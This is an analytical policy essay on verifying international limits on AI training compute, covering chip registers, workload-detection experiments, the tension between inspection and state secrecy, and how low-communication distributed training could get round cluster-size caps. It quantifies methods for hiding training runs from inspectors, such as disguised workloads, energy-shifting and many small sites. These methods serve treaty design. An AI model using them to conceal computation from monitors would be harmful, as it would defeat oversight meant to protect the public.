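Later proposals add ways to check chips from the outside, partly because these checks could work with existing hardware. The table draws mainly on *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

| Method | What it would check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Re-running samples | Whether trusted chips can reproduce the declared work | Needs trusted clusters and better tests for forged records |
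| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether the declared work explains all the chips' activity | Could be added to existing chips; needs suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | Could be added to existing chips; needs suitable taps and methods of analysis |
| Security features in chips | The chip's own signed record of its work | Basic versions exist, but are probably hackable; insecure chips may need replacing |
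| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | What staff know about undeclared work | Usable now, with uncertain results |

Sensors would have to be combined with re-running samples, because re-running checks only the work that the owner declares, while sensors help to reveal undeclared work. In principle, that pair and each of the other rows could separately support a complete verification system, so a government facing all of them would have to defeat several systems at once. For now, only the human sources are ready to use. Their value depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. A run that uses a small share of a large data centre for a few weeks might need very few accomplices.

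*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rates rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. In one version of the plan, governments would install special-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and build a shared data centre, checked by both sides, to analyse the results. The estimate assumes a determined programme, so it is little guide to when the tools will exist if governments do not pay for them. But it also rests on pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will be able to spread large runs across many small sites with little loss of efficiency.

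The methods also have a minimum scale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* focuses on thousands of advanced chips working for several months. Five thousand H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in three months, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP is well below the range these methods are meant for. Sensors in particular could miss a small run because it could fall within their margins of error.

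### Telling training from inference

Many of a large owner's chips will be doing inference, so inspectors need to distinguish training from inference. During training, the chips process a batch of data, work backwards through the model to find out how to improve it, and then update its parameters. Inference involves neither of the last two steps, and the update causes a brief dip in power use that gives training a physical signature.

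*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that detects training from readings Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, the software told training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the other work. Rahman and Tajdari also tested 20 ways of disguising training, each against software built without examples of it. Detection stayed at 90 percent or more for 15 of them but fell to 43 percent for the hardest. The chip owner's software delivers these readings, so the method works against a government only if the chips can stop that government from falsifying them.

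A probe owned by the inspectors avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped one around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. The hardest disguise to detect was again a method that trains only a small set of added parameters, with inference mixed in between updates. Detection ranged from 48 to 88 percent depending on the model, and rose to at least 98 percent when they added a rule based on the dip in power. The four disguises they tried slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, a slowdown that a determined government could probably accept.

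Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested software that learned what permitted work looks like on one H200 and flagged everything else, rather than learning to recognise training. It detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But the method depends on reference recordings that contain only permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold, the software missed one form of hidden training completely, and nothing alerted the inspectors.

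These results are encouraging, but each of the two probe experiments used a single chip, and the model in Kimpson's was tiny by current standards. False alarms could also hide a run. The rate of one per chip every 8.8 hours is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm, but it would mean about 1,900 false alarms a minute across a million chips. A year-long run of 10^25 FLOP needs only about 800 chips. Inspectors might still find it if the same chips kept triggering alarms, since random errors would be more scattered.

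Reinforcement learning creates a further problem because most of its computation may go into generating attempts, which is inference. If a developer used separate chips for this, those chips would show no parameter updates, and the software would probably classify their work correctly as inference even though it contributed to a forbidden run. Inspectors would then have to find out where the outputs went. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's paper suggests building chips that can do only inference. Such chips couldn't update parameters, but they could still generate the attempts.

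### Checking inference and accounting for the remaining time

Inspectors could confirm that chips were serving a declared model by running the same inputs through it and comparing the outputs. But the same model can give different answers to the same input even with deliberate randomness switched off. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which 1,000 repetitions of one input produced 80 different outputs. The paper offers ways to check outputs despite this variation, one of which needs 25 to 75 percent less data transfer than existing methods to detect errors equally well. Inspectors could check a random sample, since a developer who consistently used a different model would leave traces throughout.

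A related method estimates how likely the declared model was to produce a given output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses it to catch thieves who steal a model by hiding pieces of it in ordinary answers. In the paper's example, the check lengthens the time a thief needs from about one day to more than 200 days. This is good evidence that the outputs leave little room for deception, but it doesn't show that the chips did nothing else between answers.

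Measuring power use does not settle how large a training run is, even though every operation consumes energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter would fail to exclude. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies and the voltage, all of which the owner controls. An owner can run the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work, without changing the total.

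On Nvidia's A100 chips, the upper bound on hidden work was 116 percent of what the machine could do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a faster format. The researchers also found a way to hide at least 41 percent while matching the expected energy use. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, which included letting inspectors re-run the declared work under the same operating conditions, the upper bound fell to 5.9 percent.

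If the 5.9 percent figure held for H100s, an owner as large as the example state could hide up to 1.8 × 10^27 operations a year, enough for a run well above a limit of 10^27 FLOP. Inspectors therefore couldn't enforce a run cap on that state by measuring total energy use alone. They would also need methods for recognising the pattern of training, like those of Gargiulo and Kulp.

### Why a run cap also needs a chip count

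All these methods except human sources work only on chips that inspectors know about. Shavit's calculation assumes that inspectors sample from a complete register of chips, so his scheme includes tracking chips from the factory. A government with 10,000 hidden H100s could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days, and no number of inspections at its declared sites would reveal it.

A run cap therefore needs the same chip register, factory tracking and search for hidden sites as a holdings cap. If both caps are meant to prevent the same run, the search must be equally thorough, because that run would take the same number of hidden chips under either cap. With a run cap, states would not have to agree on how many chips each may own, but they would have to accept workload inspections as well as a chip count, whereas a low enough holdings cap needs only the count.

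Small failures in the two kinds of inspection could also add up. Suppose inspectors missed 40,000 H100s and could not account for 4 percent of the computing time on the state's million declared chips. Either gap alone would allow half of a 10^27 FLOP run in a year, and together they would allow the full run if the separate groups of chips could work on the same model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each check at half the size of the violation the agreement is meant to prevent.

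## What secrets would a state give up under each kind of inspection?

Inspectors who can tell whether a state is cheating usually learn other things too. A chip count reveals where a state computes and how fast it can compute, and workload inspection can reveal what it computes. A government might therefore refuse inspections even if it meant to comply. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that this is the main reason states seldom agree to limit their weapons.

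### The trade-off between transparency and security

Their model has two states, one that could arm in secret and one that monitors it. An agreement saves both of them the cost of an arms race or a war, and the monitoring state can offer part of that saving as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future payoffs, the first state will comply if:

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

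Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds, and τ is the chance that monitors detect an unsuccessful attempt. S is the largest reward the agreement can offer, G is the gain from the new weapons, and k is the cost of trying. Suppose λ is 10 percent, S is 2 and k is 1. If G is 20, monitors must detect at least 44 percent of unsuccessful attempts. If G is 25, they must detect at least 72 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

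Closer monitoring also gives the monitoring state more information it could use in a war. Beyond some point, that state would gain more by exploiting what it had learned than by keeping the agreement, so the inspected state refuses to be that open. An agreement is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating. If inspections revealed only whether the inspected state was complying, some agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

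Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. The office that had hidden the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspectors who questioned its staff might learn how to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that the trade-off between verification and secrecy can be eased. The United States first proposed inspections at any place and time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. Talks succeeded once the two sides settled on a narrower scheme. It included a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing details of other missiles.

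These cases show that the trade-off can block an agreement, but they don't show how often it was the deciding obstacle. According to Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, how the two sides would verify a deal matters only once both are open to one.

### How well the argument fits AI

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies the argument to a possible US–Chinese agreement to declare large training runs. Daley borrows a comparison from Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. A missile silo is easy to recognise, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large AI cluster has something of both, because it is visible from outside but the same chips may serve customers, researchers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces.

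The trade-off is probably milder for a holdings cap than for a run cap. Coe and Vaynman compare two nuclear bans in a similar way. Inspectors can check a ban on producing fissile material at a few large plants, but they might have to visit many military bases to check a ban on turning it into weapons. A forbidden training run is more like turning the material into weapons, because it could occupy a small part of any large cluster in the country.

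Leaks can be more damaging for AI than for most weapons because a spy who copies a model's weights has the model itself, while someone who steals a missile's design still has to build the missile. However, software can examine a secret file and then be wiped, so it doesn't retain what a human inspector would remember.

### What a chip count discloses

A register like the one in the MIRI draft would show a state's total computing speed, which a rival could use to work out how soon the state could finish a forbidden run if it left the agreement. A weak state may have more to hide here than a strong one. Coe and Vaynman write that Britain resisted arms inspections between the world wars partly because they would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A government that has promised its allies a strong AI programme could similarly worry that inspections would show how few chips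 it has.

The register would also give the location of every declared site, which an attacker could use as a list of targets. The MIRI draft discloses the locations deliberately, so that other states could disable the chips if necessary. Satellites can probably find the largest sites anyway, but the register would add smaller ones and show which sites belong to the armed forces. States have accepted similar disclosures before. Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would limit what inspectors could learn about those sites.

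Declaring chips' serial numbers would expose a state's suppliers. Nvidia could match a chip in a Chinese data centre to the company that first bought it, so an honest declaration would help the United States close the smuggling routes that supplied perhaps a third of China's stock. China might first demand an amnesty for these suppliers, or leave the smuggled chips out of its declaration.

The chip count would include classified clusters, and repeated counts would show how fast they were growing. Daley warns that even figures on chip availability and outages could reveal how reliable a state's computing is. A rival could combine these figures with satellite images, hiring and publications to track the state's projects, and later AI systems might extract more from the same records. Enforcing a cap on cluster size would also reveal the network layout, because inspectors would need to know which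 chips could work together.

### What workload inspection discloses

Under a cap on training runs, a state would reveal what inspectors learn from checking its workloads, in addition to what they learn from counting its chips. The snapshots and transcripts in Shavit's scheme contain parts of models and their training data, and the permits in the MIRI draft would also expose all the code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that even temporary access to code could pose substantial privacy and security risks.

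A company could lose its model weights, its training methods and its customers' data. A leaked training method would also help rivals get more out of every chip the treaty allowed them.

An intelligence agency has more to fear, because an outsider with the right prompts could extract confidential files that a model had processed in training, as Fortune (2026) explains. Agencies protect their secrets by giving each analyst only what they need to know, but a model trained on many of an agency's files puts those secrets in one place. A foreign government that obtained the weights could question the model for as long as it liked. Even without the weights, a government that saw the analysts' requests would learn which countries, people or weapons the agency was studying.

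Inspectors could stay outside and measure only power use, but they would learn too little. Kimpson and colleagues could rule out most hidden work only under restrictions that included re-running the declared work, which requires giving someone access to the owner's records.

### Checking the work without reading it

Several proposals would let inspectors check compliance without seeing the underlying data. They usually start with cryptographic commitments, in which inspectors receive a hash of each record when the work takes place. The hash doesn't reveal the record, but it prevents the owner from substituting a different one if inspectors ask for it later.

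Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps would send inspectors only hashes, and a glass splitter would give the owner an identical copy of that signal to check that the taps sent nothing else. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, regardless of the volume of traffic.

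These taps make it hard to get the results of secret work out of a site, but they don't stop the work. The design also assumes a commercial service with outside customers, which may not describe a military cluster. The owner must store every record that inspectors might ask for, so an intelligence agency would have to build an archive of its own secrets.

Someone still has to open the chosen records and repeat the work. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, would do this in a sealed room inside the inspected site:

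1. The inspecting state sends in the hashes it wants to check, over a one-way link.
2. The owner supplies the matching records and the settings needed to repeat the work.
3. Each state's own computers check the records against the hashes and repeat the work.
4. The two sets of computers compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree.
5. The result leaves through equipment that removes hidden signals, and both states receive the same copy.

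The records never leave the site, but the inspecting state's computers read them, so the owner has to rely on the room, the wiring and the one-way links to keep those computers from passing anything on. A computer could still leak one bit of information each time it failed on purpose, so Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a tolerable rate of failures. One bit is useless for copying a model made of trillions of bits, but it could reveal, for example, whether a certain name appears in the data.

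In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) suggests a neutral data centre that both sides oversee. The inspecting state could keep its tests secret there, so the owner couldn't prepare a model to pass them. But the owner would have to send its records to another site, which a defence ministry might find harder to accept than a sealed room in its own building.

The two sides could also try to build the measuring devices together. Nuclear researchers have attempted this for three decades and, according to Cankaya, have failed at anything more complex than extremely simple chips. A saboteur can alter the material of a chip during manufacture without changing its layout, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Cankaya therefore proposes that the two sides share only parts that contain no logic, such as glass splitters, and each bring their own computers for everything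 else.

Some commercial chips offer confidential computing, which shields data from the machine's operator while the chip processes it. Harack thinks this is good enough to begin checking commercial models, and describes a trial of privacy-preserving checks by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. But Harack would not assume it could protect state secrets from the United States or China. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers current technology better suited to checking single chips than whole frontier training runs.

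### Managed access

Arms inspectors already work near secrets under managed access, which lets the host control what they see. Under New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the host opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Baker also describes hosts escorting inspectors and examining their equipment. These arrangements still depend on political relations. Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process in 2023, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts.

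Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member may request a challenge inspection of a site it suspects. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed substances are present. No member requested such an inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, so these rules have had little testing in real disputes.

Managed access works well for a chip count, because a ministry can turn off its screens, cover anything sensitive and let inspectors read the serial numbers. It is poorly suited to workload inspection, since the host would be hiding the computer contents that the inspectors had come to check.

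### A defence ministry with 20,000 chips

Suppose a defence ministry has 20,000 H100s at one site. At 40 percent of peak speed, they would finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in 35 hours and one of 10^25 FLOP in 15 days, but would need four years for 10^27. The site would draw about 20 MW, so other states have probably seen it already. The table shows what else they would learn from a year of inspections.

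| Step | Required under | What the inspectors learn |
|---|---|---|
| The ministry registers the site | Either cap | Its location, chip types, serial numbers and network links, and the total speed of the cluster |
| Inspectors visit with escorts and count the chips | Either cap | Whether the count is right; also the building's layout, cooling and some of its security |
| The ministry reports changes, and cameras watch for removals | Either cap | When the cluster grows and when chips move |
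| The ministry declares its training runs | Run cap | How many models it trains, how large they are and when |
| Sensors record the chips' activity | Run cap | When the chips are training and when they are answering requests |
| Inspectors check records from about 150 randomly chosen chips | Run cap | In a working sealed room, only pass or fail; otherwise parts of models, training data and analysts' requests |
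| A check fails | Run cap | Whatever the ministry has to reveal to explain the failure |

The figure of 150 chips comes from Shavit's formula, assuming a limit of 10^25 FLOP and a 90 percent chance of catching a violation. If the limit were 10^27 FLOP, the ministry could argue that its cluster was too small to need workload inspection, provided the cluster couldn't join a training run at other sites.

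A state's secrets are least protected when a check fails. A technical fault could cause the failure, and the ministry might be able to clear itself only by showing the inspectors more. Cankaya wants states to agree in advance on how far such disclosures would go, but does not specify what an investigation would involve.

### Would security services agree?

Baker is cautiously optimistic that states would allow chip inspections if researchers first develop secure ways to do them. States have allowed inspectors and video cameras near secret centrifuge designs. Baker also cites an International Atomic Energy Agency report that found no substantiated leak of the information its inspectors had gathered since 1970. Harack adds that both sides can examine all of a program's code before it runs, a guarantee that no human inspector can offer.

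Some of the necessary engineering seems feasible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that proven technology, including one-way data links, is enough to build data centres that protect AI models from hostile states. But a government is less likely to trust such a data centre if it contains a rival's computers.

Daley considers it an open question whether anyone can prove compliance without revealing secrets when the adversary is a state. Better monitoring could make agreement harder. A government that fears spying will restrict access, the restrictions will leave doubts about compliance, and opponents of the agreement will use those doubts to demand more access.

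Political leaders can accept inspections over the objections of their security services. The Soviet military resisted missile inspections in the 1980s, but the political leadership concluded that the military was mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence, and accepted the inspections. That precedent is more useful for a chip count than for workload inspection, because the inspectors were checking missiles and neither side had to let a foreign computer read its classified files.

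Negotiators may well exempt defence sites from workload inspection. In 1963, as Daley recounts, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the Soviet Union offered three. The treaty they signed left out underground tests, the ones that required inspections. The later nuclear agreement with Iran covered reactors and centrifuge plants but not military bases, and Coe and Vaynman argue that Iran might have found more intrusive inspections too dangerous.

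The damage from such an exemption would depend on the limit. In a year, the ministry's 20,000 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is a quarter of a 10^27 FLOP run but enough for 250 runs of 10^24 FLOP. Under the lower limit, an exempt site would have to be capped at about 80 chips to make a forbidden run take at least a year, and inspectors would still have to count them.

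## Can a cluster-size cap hold when training can be spread across sites?

A cap on cluster size would avoid much of the conflict over secrets. A state could keep as many chips as it liked, and inspectors would check how the chips were connected, without asking what they computed. But such a cap prevents large training runs only if separate clusters can't work on the same run. That used to be a fairly safe assumption, because training needed very fast links between chips. Since 2023, researchers have developed methods that need far less communication.

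### Why training needs fast links and most inference does not

In ordinary large-scale training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model. Each group processes a different part of a batch of data and calculates one number per parameter, indicating how that parameter should change. The groups then exchange and average these numbers so that every copy is identical when the next batch starts. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips that update each other several times a second.

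For a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, one exchange is 200 GB. That takes 64 seconds over a 25 Gbit/s link and about 27 minutes at 1 Gbit/s. Training this model for 100,000 steps of 20 million tokens each would take about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The table shows how long the run would spend on communication alone, counting one 200 GB transfer per exchange.

| Link speed | One exchange | Exchange after every step | Every 100 steps | Every 500 steps |
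|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 Gbit/s | 4 seconds | 5 days | 1 hour | 13 minutes |
| 25 Gbit/s | 64 seconds | 74 days | 18 hours | 4 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 5 years | 19 days | 4 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 4.4 hours | 51 years | 6 months | 37 days |

Data centres run many 400 Gbit/s links side by side, so they can exchange data after every training step. Doing this over the internet would be far too slow. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that ordinary training of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed.

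Unlike in training, copies of a model used for inference can work on different requests without exchanging anything. Even a single copy can be split across computers joined by slow links, because each part passes on only an intermediate result for each token, about 16 kilobytes in a typical model of 72 billion parameters. In BigScience's *Petals*, volunteers each run part of a model on their own computers, generating up to six tokens a second from a model of 70 billion parameters, which is slow but usable for a chatbot. A cap on cluster size or link speed would therefore leave most inference unaffected, as long as each cluster could hold the whole model.

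### Writing the limit into rules and chips

Governments have already defined clusters by both size and link speed. The 2023 US executive order and a later proposed rule would have required owners to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second with links faster than 300 Gbit/s. The MIRI draft uses 25 Gbit/s between machines as one sign that chips belong to the same cluster. That figure is meant to be below the speed of AI hardware links but above almost any home or ordinary business internet connection.

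Chip designers could also build the limit into the hardware. Rahman's study for MIRI, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), reviews several such proposals. Under one called "Fixed set", a chip would communicate at high speed only with a group of chips approved in advance. Another would make each chip stop working unless an authority regularly renewed its licence. A third would check a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves the chip is near the server that sent the message.

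Current chips have none of these mechanisms, and engineers can't add them later unless a chip already has suitable firmware. Rahman expects Fixed set to block the communication that distributed training needs. That seems doubtful if the mechanism restricts only fast links, because the networks in Rahman's study run at 100 Mbit/s, an ordinary broadband speed. To stop training over such networks, the limit would have to cover the connections that customers use to reach an inference service.

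### How DiLoCo works

Most of the newer methods descend from one that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. The name stands for distributed low-communication training. Each site needs enough chips to train a full copy of the model, and a round of training goes as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
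2. Each site trains its copy alone for a few hundred steps, using the fast links inside the site.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. The software uses the average to update the shared starting copy, and every site begins the next round from the result.

The last step is the outer update. If θ stands for the full list of parameters, it is:

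Δ = average over all sites of (θ_start − θ_site)

θ_next = θ_start − r × (Δ + momentum)

Here r sets the size of the update, and momentum carries over part of the updates from earlier rounds. With r equal to 1 and no momentum, the new copy would be the average of the sites' copies, but Douillard and colleagues got better results with momentum.

Each exchange is as large as before, but it happens only once every 500 steps. With eight sites, a model of 150 million parameters reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 15.02. Ordinary training with the same amount of computation reached 15.30, so the method did not worsen predictions at this scale. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 percent. However, the largest model tested had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

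Later versions reduce the traffic further. Streaming DiLoCo sends one part of the model at a time while training continues, so the chips spend less time waiting. SparseLoCo sends only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, in 14 bits each, and saves the rest for later rounds. For the model with 100 billion parameters, SparseLoCo would shrink an exchange from 200 GB to about 2.7 GB, which takes 22 seconds at 1 Gbit/s.

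In the newest version, the sites no longer wait for each other. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a central program that combines updates from whichever groups of chips have sent them. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with regular failures, 16 independent groups did useful work 86 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for a single group. With this design, closing one site would not stop a run. Google's aim is reliability, so companies will probably keep improving these methods whether or not anyone wants to evade a treaty.

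Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread across sites, because much of the work is generating attempts, which is inference. The chips that generate attempts can use a model version a few steps out of date, so they don't have to wait for each update. According to Epoch AI, the company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way, and the network that generated attempts used four times as much computing power as the training chips.

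### What is lost by separating the chips

Copies of a model that train separately diverge, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, measured this effect in models from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters by comparing their loss, a measure of prediction error, with that of ordinary training. With eight copies, the loss was 3.9 percent higher for the smallest model but 1.1 percent higher for the largest. With two copies, the largest model did slightly better than under ordinary training. They then predicted results for models of 4 and 10 billion parameters and confirmed the predictions.

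Developers need a lot of extra computation to make up for a one percent difference in loss. Epoch AI estimates from the same data that training across eight sites takes 1.5 times as much computation as training at one site to produce an equally good model. If that pattern continued, training across 10,000 sites would take about six times as much.

The same rule can be used to estimate what the cap in *A Narrow Path* would achieve. If the example state's hundred clusters of 10,000 H100s worked together and needed about 2.5 times the computation, they could match the quality of a 10^27 FLOP run in about ten weeks. One of those clusters alone would take eight years, and a single cluster with all the chips would take 29 days. Rahman's more pessimistic model puts the efficiency of 101 small sites at 26 percent, but even at that rate the state would need less than four months. The cap would therefore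 slow the state by a factor of between two and four, rather than the intended factor of a hundred.

### How far developers have gone

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that train across several of their own sites from communities that pool their chips over the internet. The community projects are much smaller, but they are the hardest test of training across sites because they use the slowest connections.

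| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Chips computing 82% of the time |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | – |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 63% of a central H100 cluster |

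*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such run. Up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, alternated between training separately for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for about 70 seconds. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6 percent after training on nearly twice as many tokens. So the method can produce a sound model of this size, though Llama 2 dates from 2023. The 70-second figure is harder to believe. The paper's compression settings imply updates of about 2 GB, which would take more than two minutes to upload at the 110 Mbit/s it assumes. Participants probably had faster links.

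*Agora* (2026), by the company Pluralis Research, reports that 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a smaller model, Pluralis-8B, in 40 days while their owners joined and left as they pleased. The software splits the model itself between machines, so no participant needs enough memory for a full copy.

All four runs used more than 10^22 FLOP, above which the MIRI draft would require a permit, but none reached 10^24, where the draft would ban training. Covenant-72B used about 1/2,000 of 10^27 FLOP. That run doesn't quite show what unregistered sites could do, because eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s and would already need registration under the draft.

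Epoch AI estimates that training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about 5-fold for the largest runs. Internet runs were still about a thousand times smaller in late 2025, and at those rates they would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because the projects would struggle to attract enough chips. The largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, briefly had enough computing power for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with as much hardware as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could manage 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Based on such comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that internet runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

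That forecast is little reassurance about states, because the obstacle is persuading strangers to contribute their chips. A government that already owns a million chips, or can give orders to the companies that do, would only have to connect them.

Large companies already train across sites, using much faster links. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres about 1,000 km apart at over 96 percent of the speed it achieved in one. Lockwood's *Multicluster training* records that Google has said it trained Gemini across multiple sites. Internet2's *Building Hyperscale Infrastructure for AI Research* describes a dedicated 57.6 Tbit/s connection between two data centres 300 km apart, which could carry the 200 GB exchange in about 0.03 seconds. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a run across a dozen sites totalling 10 gigawatts feasible,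 but expects developers to build larger single sites first.

Slow links still hamper some designs. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which only a few parts of the model work on each token. If the parts are at different sites, the data for each token has to travel between them, and *HybridEP* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that limited bandwidth between data centres seriously slows this. DiLoCo avoids the problem by keeping a full copy of the model at each site, and Google reports that the newest version of DiLoCo works about as well as ordinary training for these models too.

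A link-speed cap would work much better against training that relies on a 57.6 Tbit/s cable between two known data centres than against DiLoCo. The cable is a large engineering project that inspectors could find and forbid, while DiLoCo can use the kind of internet connection an office building already has.

### The gap in MIRI's definition

The MIRI draft already forbids unregistered sites from sharing a large training run, because it counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) concedes that a ban does not guarantee enforcement. If inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger.

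Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much a developer could achieve with such sites. It assumes that each site has at most 16 H100-equivalents and a 100 Mbit/s connection, and that the developer trains for about two years. Companies now keep their runs much shorter because the field moves fast, and a long run soon falls behind later runs on better chips. A treaty that slowed progress would remove this reason to keep runs short, so a violator could train for longer.

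| Size of run | Sites | Hardware cost | Ordinary run that gives equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

The first two columns already account for the work lost by separating the sites, and the last also adjusts for limited memory. A small site can train only a model that fits on its chips, so a developer with a lot of computation must use it on a model too small to benefit fully. The setup in the last row costs over 120 times as much as the one in the second, but gives a model worth only about three times as much computation. Small sites are therefore a fairly cheap way to get around a limit of 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP, but a poor way to approach the runs of 10^27 FLOP that other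 proposals would ban.

The original definition was also weakest on memory, because it measured only speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are about as fast as 16 H100s but have more than three times the memory (4,000 GB versus 1,280 GB). MIRI has therefore changed the definition, and the current draft by Scher and colleagues covers any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either speed or memory. Ordinary research workstations and single AI servers stay well below the new limit of 1,280 GB.

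MIRI's April post says that the change "nearly doubles" the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model, while its full report in May puts the increase at roughly 50 percent for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Both say that a violator would need about five times as many sites. The post also says the change closes the loophole, but Rahman's more modest claim, that it makes violations more expensive and complicated, is better supported. In the simulator, the cheapest run of 10^24 FLOP uses two sites with 16 H100s each, which is exactly the permitted memory, so the new limit would not prevent a run just over the threshold for MIRI's own ban.

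All these figures are extrapolations. The simulator is based on experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies, while the larger estimates assume up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B provided a partial check, and compression worked better there than the simulator had originally assumed. Other assumptions favour the violator, including an unlimited supply of fresh training data and no delays from hardware failures. Rahman is confident that distributed runs can exceed the existing thresholds but much less confident about exact figures above 10^26 FLOP.

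### Finding a run spread across many sites

Sites with 16 H100s draw so little power that satellites would not help to find them. Rahman rates the other options as follows.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
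| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |

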